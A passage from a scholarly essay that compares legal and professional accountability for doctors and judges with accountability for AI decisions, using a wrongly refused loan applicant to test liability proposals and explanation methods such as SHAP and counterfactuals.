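Eight years later, the UK Supreme Court limited this duty in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Neil McCulloch had died at 39 of a heart condition the day after leaving hospital, and his family argued that his cardiologist should have told him about anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. She had not considered them appropriate because he was not in pain when she saw him and the diagnosis was unclear. The court held that she did not have to mention a treatment she thought unreasonable, provided that a responsible body of medical opinion supported her. Its press summary, *McCulloch and others (Appellants)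 v Forth Valley Health Board (Respondent)* (2023), illustrates the rule with a case in which ten treatments are possible. If the doctor, with such support, rules out six, she need only tell the patient about the other four, plus the option of no treatment if that is reasonable.

The court worried that a wider duty would overwhelm patients with information and force doctors to describe treatments they thought inappropriate. *Disappointingly clinical*, a critique of the ruling, argues that the decision contradicts *Montgomery* and could undo much of the progress that case made. The criticism has merit for answerability in particular, because a patient cannot question a doctor's decision to exclude six treatments she has never heard of.

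### The standard of care

British courts judge diagnosis and treatment by a test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). Doctors are not negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that a court may, in a rare case, reject that opinion if it cannot withstand logical analysis.

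The trial in *McCulloch* shows how much discretion the *Bolam* test leaves doctors. One expert said that doctors usually prescribe anti-inflammatory drugs even to patients without pain, to reduce the fluid around the heart. Another saw no benefit beyond pain relief and pointed to McCulloch's history of stomach trouble. The judge found neither view unreasonable. Under *Bolam* he could not simply prefer one expert to the other, so the family lost on this point.

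A doctor can pass the *Bolam* test without having made the best decision. An expert witness who never met the patient may defend the decision with better reasons than the doctor had at the time. People also often misreport their own reasons, which is a separate problem. The *Montgomery* court refused to extend *Bolam* to the discussion of risks because doctors who disagree about what to tell patients may agree on the medical science and differ only in how much they respect their patients.

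A *Bolam* test for lenders would do little to help the loan applicant. If responsible lenders commonly use a credit score cutoff of 620, the decision to refuse her would pass the test, even if other responsible lenders would have accepted her. She would do better to claim that the missed payment wasn't hers, since no responsible lenders defend using the wrong person's file.

### What the records preserve

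A patient's ability to challenge any of this later depends partly on what the doctor wrote down. In a short note after seeing McCulloch, his cardiologist recorded that his heart scan was essentially unchanged, listed the signs that counted against dangerous pressure on the heart, and admitted that she was "not certain where to go for a diagnosis from here". The note did not mention anti-inflammatory drugs. The court learned why she hadn't prescribed them from her evidence at a trial almost eight years later. She accepted that the note left out some of what she and McCulloch had discussed, and said she hadn't thought a complete history necessary.

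Human records are often incomplete, and the gaps can hurt either side of a dispute. *Medical liability claims in gynaecologic care*, a study of Dutch claims from 2005 to 2022, reports that the medical file was inadequate in 16% of them. Of the claims with inadequate files, 70% were accepted or settled. Poor files weaken the legal defence, according to the study, so hospitals have a reason to keep good ones.

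### Complaints, peer review and lawsuits

A patient who thinks something went wrong can start by asking the hospital what happened. In England, healthcare providers have a duty of candour, a legal obligation to be honest and open when care goes wrong. The National Audit Office's *Costs of clinical negligence* (2025) reports that people involved in the system doubt how well individual providers apply it. It also cites a 2025 government review, which found the complaints system confusing and the replies often late and poor. Some patients therefore sue to get an explanation. AvMA, a British charity for harmed patients, says that many sue only after other attempts to get one have failed.

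It is less clear how many patients who bring claims would be satisfied by a good explanation. Assame, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) review the English research in *Understanding the factors that shape patient choices in bringing a claim*. In a 1990s survey of 227 people taking legal action, severe harm was the main motive, but respondents also wanted an explanation, an admission of negligence, better care for others and someone held to account. In a 2001 survey of the general public, 45% chose an apology and explanation as the best response to severe harm. By 2013 only 15% did, while the share who preferred practical support had risen from 5% to 35%. According to Assame and colleagues, the common belief that explanations and apologies prevent lawsuits rests more on anecdote than on rigorous research.

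The doctor may have to answer to colleagues inside the hospital. In American peer review, a committee made up mainly of doctors examines cases that ended badly and compares the doctor's conduct with usual practice. It can dismiss the concern or recommend that the hospital withdraw the doctor's right to practise there. This is a full account in Bovens's terms, but the patient is not part of the forum.

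Even if a harmed patient sues, the law often keeps her from seeing the peer review of her care. According to *Professional Self-Regulation in Medicine*, peer review materials, including admissions of error, are shielded from discovery, the procedure by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. The justification is that doctors will speak frankly about mistakes only in confidence, and that frank discussion makes care safer. If this is right, secrecy helps future patients by withholding information from the one who was harmed. But the chapter calls the evidence that peer review leads to learning and improvement disappointing.

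The judgments of doctors who review their colleagues are also open to doubt. Committee members are unpaid, and they may go easy on a colleague who is a friend or who sends them patients. Other doctors have abused the process to drive out a competitor. One victim, Timothy Patrick, received $2.2 million in an antitrust case in the 1980s. Doctors then grew more reluctant to serve on committees, and Congress gave legal immunity to those who review colleagues in good faith.

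A lawsuit, by contrast, lets a patient take her own complaint to an outside forum. In England she has to show that a breach of the duty of care directly caused her harm. If she succeeds against a National Health Service (NHS) provider, the NHS pays, not the individual doctor. NHS Resolution, the public body that handles these claims, says that in 2024–25 it resolved 83% without litigation and that 99.8% did not go to trial. Avoiding trial saves money and distress, but a patient who settles may receive compensation without a court establishing what happened. Claims over treatment that involved AI raise further problems of proof.

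The most serious professional sanction is the loss of a licence. It protects later patients, and Haupt points out that the threat of discipline gives doctors a reason to follow professional standards. But revoking a licence doesn't compensate the patient who was harmed or explain anything to her. American licensing boards also defer to hospital peer reviews, so if colleagues overlook poor care, the board may well never act on it. The number of licences revoked would therefore be a poor measure of how many doctors had practised badly.

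### How a judge answers

People who lose in court usually didn't choose their judge, and the judge doesn't need their consent to rule against them. But they do get reasons, and the appeal in *Montgomery* shows why reasons are useful. The trial judge had found that Montgomery would have refused a caesarean even if the doctor had warned her, and therefore that the lack of a warning had not caused the injury. In his written opinion, he set out what he said was the evidence on this point, quoted Montgomery's testimony and rejected it as unreliable.

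Because the judge had written down his reasoning, Montgomery's lawyers could show what he had left out. The doctor had testified that Montgomery would "no doubt" have asked for a caesarean. The opinion also showed that he had considered the wrong risk. He asked how Montgomery would have reacted to the very small chance of grave injury to the baby, when the doctor should have told her about the 9–10% chance of shoulder dystocia. A first appeal court upheld his finding, but the Supreme Court reversed it more than fifteen years after the birth.

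Appeals are limited too, because higher courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. They do so only if the judge made an error of law, made a crucial finding with no basis in the evidence, failed to understand or consider relevant evidence, or made a finding that nobody could reasonably explain or justify. This resembles the *Bolam* test. If a judge considered everything and reached a mistaken but defensible conclusion, it will probably survive an appeal, just as a doctor who did the same would survive a lawsuit.

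Judges in common-law countries generally don't pay damages for wrong decisions. Almost every case has a loser, and if losers could sue the judge, each judgment might lead to another lawsuit in which a second court would have to decide the first case again. Judges would also have a personal reason to favour whichever side seemed more likely to sue. An appeal has the advantage of changing the decision itself, but someone who spent years under a wrong judgment may get nothing for those years.

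The loan applicant is more like a losing litigant than an injured patient. She may not have suffered an injury that a court could easily put a price on. She needs written reasons specific enough for her to see that someone else's missed payment is in her file, and she needs access to someone who can reverse the refusal.

### How often doctors are held to account

The best-known evidence comes from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which looked for negligence in hospital records rather than in lawsuits. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) matched a random sample of patients in New York State with the state's malpractice claims. *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000) used a similar method in two states with less litigation.

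| | New York, 1984 | Utah and Colorado, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records in the sample | 31,429 | 14,700 |
| Negligent injuries found | 280 | 161 |
| Negligent injuries followed by a claim | 8 | 4 |
| Estimated chance that a negligent injury leads to a claim | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Negligent injuries per claim, statewide | 7.6 | 5.1 in Utah, 6.7 in Colorado |

The New York estimate of 1.5% is lower than 8 divided by 280 because Localio and colleagues weighted the sample to represent the whole state. Although there was one claim for every 7.6 negligent injuries, far fewer than 13% of those injuries led to a claim, because most claims concerned something else. In Utah and Colorado, 14 of the 18 claims that Studdert and colleagues matched to their sample involved no negligence that the reviewers could find, and 10 involved no injury from medical care.

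These percentages are rough because there were so few claims. The reviewers also had only the medical records, so they may have missed negligence that nobody wrote down. A claim without negligence isn't necessarily frivolous, because if a hospital won't explain what happened, a patient may have to sue to learn that nobody was at fault.

Minor injuries explain only part of the gap. When Studdert and colleagues counted only negligent injuries that caused significant or major disability, the chance of a claim rose from 2.5% to 3.8%. They also found that, compared with people who claimed, negligently injured patients in Colorado who made no claim had seven times the odds of being 75 or older and 3.6 times the odds of being on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Lawsuits therefore seem to work worst for people who already have the most trouble finding a lawyer.

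These figures are decades old. Assame and colleagues cite a more recent figure from the National Audit Office, that 4% of harmed patients in England make a claim. It covers everyone harmed, including those whose doctors did nothing wrong, so it doesn't show that claiming has become more common since the American studies.

Claiming is also expensive and slow. The National Audit Office counted 13,329 settled claims in England in 2024–25, 48% of them without damages. In claims settled for £25,000 or less, about three-quarters of the total, legal costs came to £143 million and damages to £39 million. Assame and colleagues found that patients with small claims may struggle to find a lawyer. McCulloch died in 2012. His family got a full public account of his care, but they lost their case in the final ruling in 2023.

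If 1,000 people were wrongly refused loans and brought claims at the same rate as negligently injured patients in the New York study, about 15 would claim, and not all of those would win. Some of the other 985 might get an apology or a correction by complaining, but the study did not measure those outcomes. A lender using AI could match doctors' record on lawsuits and still leave nearly everyone it had wronged without a remedy. It would be harder to match what is required of doctors before anything goes wrong, because the people who built an applicant's credit score probably needed no licence, owed her no loyalty and never had to explain anything to her.

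## Whether AI can be held to the standard of a human expert

Few patients understand how a cardiologist reads a heart scan, yet it's usually sensible to follow the cardiologist's advice. If people can reasonably rely on an expert whose reasoning they can't understand, perhaps they can rely on an opaque AI system on the same terms. *AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) argues that they sometimes can.

### Ross's argument from deference

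Ross starts from the philosopher John Hardwig's 1985 argument that a layperson can have good reasons to believe an expert without having the expert's evidence. The layperson has not done the research, could not do it competently, and may not understand the results, but she still has better grounds for believing the expert than for trusting her own reasoning. For example, people rely on forecasts when deciding whether to leave home before a hurricane, though hardly any of them could check the forecast.

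Ross thinks trust in experts depends more on institutions than on the experts' good character. Professional bodies certify experts and can withdraw certification. Experts who trained separately also tend to agree, and when a few dissent, a layperson can reasonably follow a large majority. Ross thinks people mostly want transparency in AI as evidence that a system is trustworthy. If certification and agreement provide that evidence for doctors, they might also provide it for a model that nobody can fully explain.

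Ross does not conclude that anyone may use opaque AI for anything. Where a decision could substantially affect someone's welfare, Ross adapts Hardwig's criteria into three conditions:

1. Neither people nor transparent models have performed the task on the intended scale.
2. No transparent model could practically perform it.
3. Nobody can satisfactorily explain the opaque model in the time the task allows.

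The last condition rules out a company that could explain its model but doesn't want to pay to do so. Ross also requires the benefits of success to outweigh the harms of failure, and wants people to stay involved to weigh competing values and watch for bias.

Ross accepts that many existing uses of opaque AI may fail these conditions. Credit scoring probably does, because a transparent model may well predict defaults about as accurately. Ross quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wrote in 2019 that she had not yet found a high-stakes decision that required a complete black box. The refused loan applicant could therefore cite Ross's conditions against a lender whose score nobody can explain.

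Ross's conditions are easy to state, but the institutions are harder to copy. People learned to trust professional bodies over a long history, and AI's history is short. Ross tentatively suggests measuring a model's history in epochs, which are complete passes through its training data, instead of years. But medicine built its record by treating new patients, and another pass through old data doesn't test a model on anything new. Ross's other suggestion, to look for agreement among models with different designs and training data, is better, but it still wouldn't protect the applicant. Ten independent models could all refuse her if they all read a file containing another woman's missed payment.

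A more basic problem is that the lender defers to the score, but the applicant is harmed if it is wrong. Hardwig's layperson, by contrast, decides what to believe, and Ross's examples are mostly of people who act on an expert's word in their own lives. Showing that the lender reasonably believes the score doesn't show that it may refuse the applicant without a reply. In medicine, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that an algorithm's reliability can justify a doctor in believing its results, but that the doctor still has to deliberate about what to do with them.

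### Kim's three criteria

In *Can AI become an Expert?*, Kim (2024) replies to Ross that being an expert takes more than being right. Experts also pass on and develop their knowledge, and they belong to a community that checks it. Kim derives the criteria of trust, explainability and responsibility from this and argues that AI fails all three. Kim's main examples are self-driving cars and the Go-playing program AlphaGo, neither of which produces verbal explanations. Current language models can give reasons and reply to questions, so some of Kim's argument should be reconsidered.

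Kim says that people expect a machine to do a set task but expect an expert to exercise judgment, and that this judgment may surprise them. To trust it, they need a rough idea of what the expert is trying to do and why. Kim borrows an example from the philosopher David Danks. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road slows down in case a child is chasing it. A self-driving car might register the ball only as an obstacle and swerve around it at full speed, and passengers who assumed that the car understood the situation as they did would be badly mistaken.

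This example is less persuasive for language models, which can readily say that a child may follow the ball. Their users can often predict roughly what they will advise. Kim's point still holds in a narrower form, because people know why a human expert might mislead them, for example to make money or avoid blame, and have some idea when to be wary. A model can be wrong without any such motive, and it may get an easy question wrong after answering several hard ones correctly.

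Kim also argues that experts can examine each other's reasoning, whereas with opaque AI they can check only how accurate it is. This objection applies to credit scores and other bare predictions, which contain no steps to check, but not to every output of an opaque system. If a model writes a mathematical proof, a mathematician can check each step, however the model found it.

Kim argues that experts ought to explain their knowledge at a level that suits the listener. Since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, experts must be able to do this, and Kim says opaque AI never can. That is no longer true, because current language models can explain logic as the teacher in Kim's example does, using everyday language for beginners and truth tables for more advanced students. AlphaGo, by contrast, gave players only the chance of winning after each possible move, so they had to work out for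 themselves why a move was good.

But explaining a subject is different from explaining a decision. A language model can teach the applicant what usually lowers a credit score. It can also write a convincing paragraph about why she scored 580, but checking whether that paragraph is true requires separate tests. This part of Kim's criterion still holds, though human experts don't always meet it either.

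Kim also uses the legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez's distinction between a probable prediction and a plausible explanation. "People with records like this often default" is a prediction. "This missed payment belongs to someone with the same name" is an explanation that may be unlikely in general but could be the best one for what is in a particular file. A scoring model wouldn't produce that explanation, but a language model that read the whole file might, and so might an attentive loan officer. The distinction is therefore a stronger objection to scoring models than to AI as a whole.

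Kim's point about responsibility holds up best. Kim includes duties that experts have before anything goes wrong, such as intellectual honesty. Weather forecasters, for instance, have to decide how strongly to warn people about a possible hurricane. If they stress the worst case, more people will prepare, but people will start to ignore them after too many false alarms. A current language model can weigh these considerations when wording a warning, but it can't pay compensation or lose its livelihood if the warning is bad.

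This doesn't refute Ross, who never proposed that the model itself should answer for mistakes. Kim considers passing responsibility to developers and users, but says duties such as intellectual honesty don't belong to either. That seems wrong, at least for companies. A developer that hides its model's known errors is being dishonest, and so is a lender that tells applicants their score is beyond dispute.

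### The testimony gap

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that a machine's lack of responsibility also affects what its outputs can be used to justify. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means committing to defend it and to act accordingly. A two-year-old who says the house is on fire but shows no sign of leaving doesn't understand what he has said. A parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" at red objects isn't asserting anything either.

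Sparrow and Flenady compare an AI's outputs to a parrot's squawks. They argue that nobody can hold a machine responsible for a claim, so it can't give testimony, and its outputs justify a belief or action only if a person vouches for them. People rarely notice this "testimony gap" because someone, such as a manufacturer or regulator, has usually already vouched for the machine.

A lender that refuses an applicant because of her score is vouching for that score. If she disputes it, the fact that a model produced it might excuse the employee who read it to her, but it doesn't justify the refusal. According to Sparrow and Flenady, the person who vouches need not understand everything inside the machine. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgment has watched it work reliably for long enough. They also warn against making people answer for outputs they had no means of checking.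 Most call-centre staff would be in that position.

Sparrow and Flenady's claim that a machine's outputs provide no reason for belief by themselves is too strong. They report that Brandom himself concedes that a listener can infer from a reliable parrot that something red is nearby. People learn the temperature from a thermometer in much the same way. A mathematician who checks a machine's proof also gains a reason to believe the theorem, although Sparrow and Flenady could reply that the mathematician is now the one vouching for it. Their argument works better as an account of who must answer for a decision. A machine's score may be good evidence that a loan applicant would default, but someone at the lender would still have to defend using it against her.

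### Whether AI faces a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. People often don't know what led to their decisions, and they invent reasons afterwards. For example, they quote a researcher who says that a well-dressed young person has a better chance with a human credit checker than an "unshaven, dishevelled bloke". A loan officer who refused the second man would probably give his income as the reason, not his appearance.

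Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions and consider what the explanation should contain. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays home on Saturday because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house, people accept that explanation without asking about her neurons. Judges and officials also give practical reasons like these, and Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should have to provide something similar rather than an account of their inner workings.

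In 2018, a committee of the British House of Lords opposed using any AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could generate a "full and satisfactory explanation". Critics object that such a rule might keep a more accurate system out of hospitals while doctors continued to rely on hunches. Three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) suggest that people do apply a double standard, demanding less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), the researchers' explanation is that people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. These findings don't settle whether the higher standard for AI is justified.

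Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that algorithms should sometimes be held to a higher standard of transparency than humans. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The plane's stability system relied heavily on one sensor, which failed. Investigators had to examine the design to find this fault, because it doesn't show up in a description based on beliefs and desires, in which the system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. They add that people have more responsibility for how software behaves because engineers can redesign it far more easily than anyone can change a brain.

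They also doubt that every system has practical reasons to report. An image classifier may recognise dogs by combining the colours of many pixels in a way that matches no human concept, so an explanation that it "believed dogs have four legs" would be made up. Another program might approximate what the classifier does in terms people understand, but nobody could be sure the approximation was faithful.

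In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that people and AI are equally opaque, but points out that human opacity is more familiar. Human minds evolved slowly and resemble one another, so people know roughly what kinds of mistakes to expect. AI systems vary widely and change quickly, and they may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. Hill says this is not a double standard, because people should not entrust their decisions to a new and equally unpredictable kind of human either. He is perhaps too generous to human lenders, whose prejudices did harm even though they were predictable.

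Much of this dispute can be resolved by asking who wants the explanation. The applicant needs practical reasons, and a diagram of the model would be of little use to her. But an investigator who suspects that a faulty data feed has lowered scores across the applicant's town needs to know how the system works. Zerilli and colleagues have the better case about what to tell the applicant, and Günther and Kasirzadeh have the better case about what to show the investigator.

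For decisions by public authorities, an article on Verfassungsblog reaches a similar conclusion to Zerilli and colleagues. It recommends keeping the existing human standard of explanation, partly because the authority then remains fully responsible however it reached the decision. People can also question the authority in ordinary language. This works only if the authority knows its actual reasons, which is the difficulty Günther and Kasirzadeh raise.

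An investigator can also test an AI model by running a loan applicant's file through it twice, once with a missed payment and once without it, changing nothing else. This test doesn't work on a loan officer, who would remember the file the second time. Where the test is easy to run, there is good reason to require it of AI even though nobody can require it of a person.

### What transfers from professionals to AI

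Professional accountability combines several mechanisms, and they don't all transfer to AI in the same way. The table uses doctors as its main example.

| Mechanism | Human professional | AI system | What transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Training, examinations and a licence | Tests before release | To the system |
| Duty to the client | Loyalty and care | None of its own, though it can follow rules that protect the client | Only to the organisation |
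| Reasons on request | Can give reasons, but may be mistaken about them | A language model can give reasons that may not be the real ones; a bare score gives none | The system can supply material, but only the organisation can owe the reply |
| Peer scrutiny | Colleagues review cases, often confidentially | Experts can check outputs and rerun cases | To the system, if the organisation allows access |
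| Sanction | Damages, discipline or loss of a licence | Withdrawal, which costs the system nothing | Damages and fines only to the organisation; fear of personal ruin to neither |
| Learning from error | May learn from a bad case | Developers can correct or retrain it | To the system, if the organisation collects its errors |

Of the standards applied to human experts, entry tests are the easiest to apply to AI. Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026) describes a proposal by the physician Eric Bressman and colleagues to license medical AI through a process modelled on the one for doctors, with rigorous training before release. But a test result is probably weaker evidence of a model's competence than of a doctor's. Examiners can assume that a human candidate who answers hard questions about the heart also has common sense. They can also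 assume that the same person will be practising next year, whereas a developer may update a model substantially within weeks of its test.

Learning from error could work better for AI than for doctors. When a doctor learns from a mistake, other doctors may go on making it, but a developer can correct every copy of a model. Errors are also more dangerous when every copy shares them, since one fault can affect everyone whose file the model processes. And a complaint to a lender will not change the model unless the lender passes it on and the developer acts on it.

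The duty to a client has to rest with an organisation. TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* cites the law professor Nita Farahany's point that doctors have a fiduciary duty to their patients and ChatGPT does not. Some companies now invite people to share their medical records with chatbots, and such a company could accept a duty to act in those people's interests. It would be harder to impose the same duty on a lender, which would have to put a loan applicant's interests before its own financial interests.

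Neither an AI system nor the organisation behind it fears personal consequences as a human expert does. A doctor approving a risky operation knows that she may have to defend it, and this can change her mind. Rotella worries in *Your AI sycophant will see you now* that AI lacks this fear and will agree when it should advise against something. A company that fears lawsuits can train its model to be cautious, but it does so in advance and for all users at once. The lack of personal fear isn't always a disadvantage, because fear can also lead doctors to order unnecessary tests. But it may mean that no one who decided a person's case had anything to lose by getting it wrong.

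### Professional liability for developers

Sharma (2025) proposes restoring some of this personal stake by making AI engineering a profession. Basic errors in a system for life-or-death use would then count as malpractice, which would presumably make engineers more reluctant to sell a shoddy product to a hospital. One objection is that large teams build these systems, so several people might have been able to catch a fault without any one of them clearly being to blame, as with the Ariane 5 rocket.

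In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) asks whether American courts should judge developers by a professional standard of care. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care. In a malpractice case, it decides only whether the professional departed from the field's customary practices, not whether those practices are reasonable. This resembles the British *Bolam* test for doctors. Choi stresses that the standard is neither higher nor lower than the ordinary one. It protects professionals from juries that would blame them for every bad outcome, but still holds liable those who fall below the field's minimum.

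Choi thinks this special treatment is justified for an occupation that meets three tests: the science is uncertain, so practitioners have to rely on judgment; bad outcomes are unavoidable even in competent work; and society needs the service anyway. A licence or a code of ethics is neither necessary nor sufficient. AI developers meet the first test for now, because they choose learning methods and settings partly by trial and error. They also meet the second, since even a well-made model only approximates the world.

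In 2024, Choi doubted that AI was essential to society. He compared it to early aviation, which American law treated as so dangerous that airlines and manufacturers were strictly liable for crashes, meaning they had to pay even if they had been careful. He therefore recommended strict liability for AI for the time being. Once AI becomes part of ordinary life, he thought courts should apply the malpractice standard where experts still have to use their discretion, and ordinary negligence where they can agree on what good work requires.

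That change may be getting closer. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* cites a Lloyds Banking Group survey in which 56% of British adults had used AI for financial questions in the previous year. But widespread use doesn't make a service essential, and most of those people could presumably have found the information elsewhere.

Both of Choi's standards have drawbacks. Strict liability might discourage companies from offering systems that would prevent more harm than they cause, and Choi says this risk makes many policymakers hesitate. The malpractice standard would let developers defend a careless practice by showing that it was customary. Choi acknowledges that professionals can protect one another through a "conspiracy of silence". He also notes that some of the most prominent people in AI don't believe the field can govern itself, which weakens the case for deferring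 to its customs.

A professional standard for developers would also fail to address the applicant's problem. If the model scored her file correctly but the file was wrong, the developer did nothing that a careful professional would have avoided. Whoever put another woman's missed payment in the file made the mistake, and the lender may be responsible for failing to correct it.

### Duties on organisations that offer advice

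A related debate in 2026 concerned chatbots that give advice people usually get from licensed professionals. Haupt had proposed that regulators start from the existing law on professional advice. In *New York's Wrong State of Mind for AI*, Londoño (2026) describes a New York bill, S7263, that would make developers liable when their models give advice in regulated fields such as law and medicine. The bill passed out of a state Senate committee in March. Londoño objects that such bills raise constitutional and compliance problems, and reads this one as an attempt to stop people from getting professional advice from chatbots at all.

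Supporters of liability in New York describe a narrower aim. An opinion piece in City & State (2026) argues that chatbots should not claim to be doctors or lawyers, and that people should be able to seek damages if one does and gives bad advice. Chatbots could still discuss medicine and law if they didn't pose as licensed professionals. This rule is easier to defend, but a company could avoid it by removing the job title without changing the advice.

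Rotella would require only a prominent warning, shown before the conversation starts, that the user isn't talking to a licensed professional. Companies that displayed it could receive some legal protection in return, whereas a doctor, Choi notes, can't escape a malpractice claim by having the patient sign a waiver. The warning is cheap and doesn't keep anyone from asking a question they can't afford to take to a lawyer. But the City & State piece says disclaimers are proving insufficient, and PYMNTS reports that a British regulator found more than a quarter of UK consumers trust ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, with little awareness that they lack the protections that cover licensed advisers.

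A broader proposal would regulate organisations instead of licensing their algorithms. CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, a summary for professional regulators, lists one author's proposed duties for those who develop or deploy AI for professional purposes: testing its accuracy, disclosing its limitations, providing human oversight, identifying conflicts of interest, keeping records, and accepting liability for foreseeable harm. These duties fit the mechanisms for holding experts to account that can transfer only to an organisation. They are also expensive to meet, and a company might respond by having its chatbot refuse medical and legal questions, which would most hurt people who have no other source of advice.

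The line between information and professional advice is also hard to draw. A chatbot that explains how courts treat unpaid rent is giving information, but the answer starts to look like legal advice once a tenant describes her own lease and asks whether to stop paying. A rule that protects only the person who receives advice would give a claim to the lender who uses a scoring model, not to the loan applicant. To protect the applicant, lawmakers would have to extend professional duties from advice to decisions.

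## Whether the reasons given are the real reasons

A lender may accept that it owes a refused applicant reasons and still give her reasons that had little to do with the refusal. A faithful explanation reports what produced the decision. Lenders that use AI commonly produce reasons in one of three ways: they calculate how much each fact in the applicant's file contributed to the decision, tell her what would have changed it, or ask a language model to state its reasoning. The first two can be perfectly faithful without showing whether the lender made a mistake. It is often hard to tell whether a language model's explanation is faithful.

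### Two ways to explain one score

Most real credit models are more complicated, but an invented formula makes the first two methods easy to check:

Score = 600 + monthly income in euros/50 − 40 per missed payment − 30 for a recent move

The lender requires 590 on this scale. The applicant earns €2,000 a month, has one missed payment on file and moved recently. She therefore scores 600 + 40 − 40 − 30 = 570, and the lender refuses her.

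*Feature attribution* gives each fact in the file a share of the result. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) lists it among the most common ways to explain an AI model after training. The shares depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Suppose this baseline applicant earns €3,000, has missed no payments and hasn't moved, and so scores 660. The attributions then divide the 90-point gap between the two applicants' scores among the facts in the file.

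A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In the last column of the table, one fact changes at a time and the others stay the same.

| Fact | Refused applicant | Baseline applicant | Attribution | Change that would have led to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,000 | €3,000 | −20 | €1,000 more (score 590) |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −40 | No missed payment (score 610) |
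| Recent move | Yes | No | −30 | No move (score 600) |

Everything in the table is true, but a different baseline would give different attributions. If the lender compared her with someone who also earns €2,000 but has a clean record, income would get a share of zero. She might conclude that her income had nothing to do with her score.

Attributing a decision to individual facts is harder when the effect of one fact depends on another. A popular method called SHAP handles this with a solution from game theory. It fills in the applicant's facts one at a time, measures how much the model's average output changes with each one, and averages each fact's change over every possible order. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method formally.

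For example, suppose a second formula deducts nothing for a missed payment or a move alone, but 70 points for both together. The applicant still scores 570. Starting from the same baseline, if the missed payment is added first, it subtracts nothing and the move then subtracts 70 points. In the other order, the missed payment subtracts the 70. SHAP averages the two orders and gives each factor −35. These figures are close to the −40 and −30 from the first formula, but the two formulas can give other people very different scores. Someone who missed a payment but hasn't moved loses 40 points under the first formula and none under the second.

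### Choosing which true explanation to give

The lender can choose which of the three counterfactuals to tell the applicant. If it mentions the missed payment, she may realize the same day that the payment was another woman's. If it mentions only income, she may spend a year looking for a better-paid job while the error stays in her file.

Several different changes can each be enough to reverse the same decision. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call this the "Rashomon problem". Software usually handles it by searching for the smallest change. But there is no neutral way to decide whether €1,000 of income is a smaller change than one missed payment, so whoever designs the search has to choose how to compare them.

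The best counterfactual also depends on what the applicant wants to do. Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which means getting a better decision next time, from contesting a decision already made. For recourse, she needs to know about things she can change, but to contest a decision she may also need to know about things she can't, such as her age or race, because the lender may have no right to count them. In their example, a job applicant named Kenji would have been hired if he'd had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The second counterfactual gives him grounds for complaint even if the software ranks the first as the smaller change.

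Huang and Grote point out that asking a lender to test every feature it isn't allowed to use soon requires a large number of tests, because a model might treat white applicants and men no better in general but still favour white men. The lender therefore has to test combinations of features, and with ten features, each with one alternative value, there are 1,023 combinations.

Advice based on counterfactuals can fail too, because it usually treats facts as independent. Suppose the applicant waits until her move is no longer recent, which brings her score to 600. She then takes a job that pays €500 more but requires her to move to another town. Her higher income adds 10 points and the new move subtracts 30, so her score falls to 580 and the lender refuses her again.

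All of this assumes an honest lender. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that most people who request an explanation have interests opposed to those of the provider, who may therefore manipulate it. Huang and Grote report that choosing the counterfactuals that suit the decision-maker, from many true ones, is called "explanation hacking".

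A company could also lie about its reasons. AlgorithmWatch's *“Explainable AI” doesn’t work for online services* describes a proof by the computer scientists Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan that a user cannot detect such a lie from a single explanation given by a remote system. They compare the system to a nightclub bouncer who has orders to turn away people of colour and tells one of them that he is wearing the wrong shoes. The man cannot tell that the bouncer is lying. He might find out if he saw the bouncer admit someone else in the same shoes, but borrowers rarely see each other's files.

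### Why explanations cannot show that a decision was wrong

A more basic limit is that even an honest and complete explanation may not show that a decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proved that popular explanation methods can reveal an error somewhere near a person's case but do not establish that the decision about that person was wrong.

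They distinguish two ways a refusal can be wrong by the lender's own standards. It is *normatively incorrect* if the applicant would have repaid the loan. It is *epistemically incorrect* if the true facts about her, of the kinds the lender considers, give her a high enough chance of repaying to pass the lender's cutoff. The lender doesn't know whether she would repay or what her true chance of repaying is. It has only a model's estimate, based on a file that may contain mistakes.

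Many writers have hoped that people could find errors by comparing explanations with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues test this idea on 1,000 German credit records. One of their models refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. This looks absurd, since asking for more money shouldn't make anyone a safer borrower.

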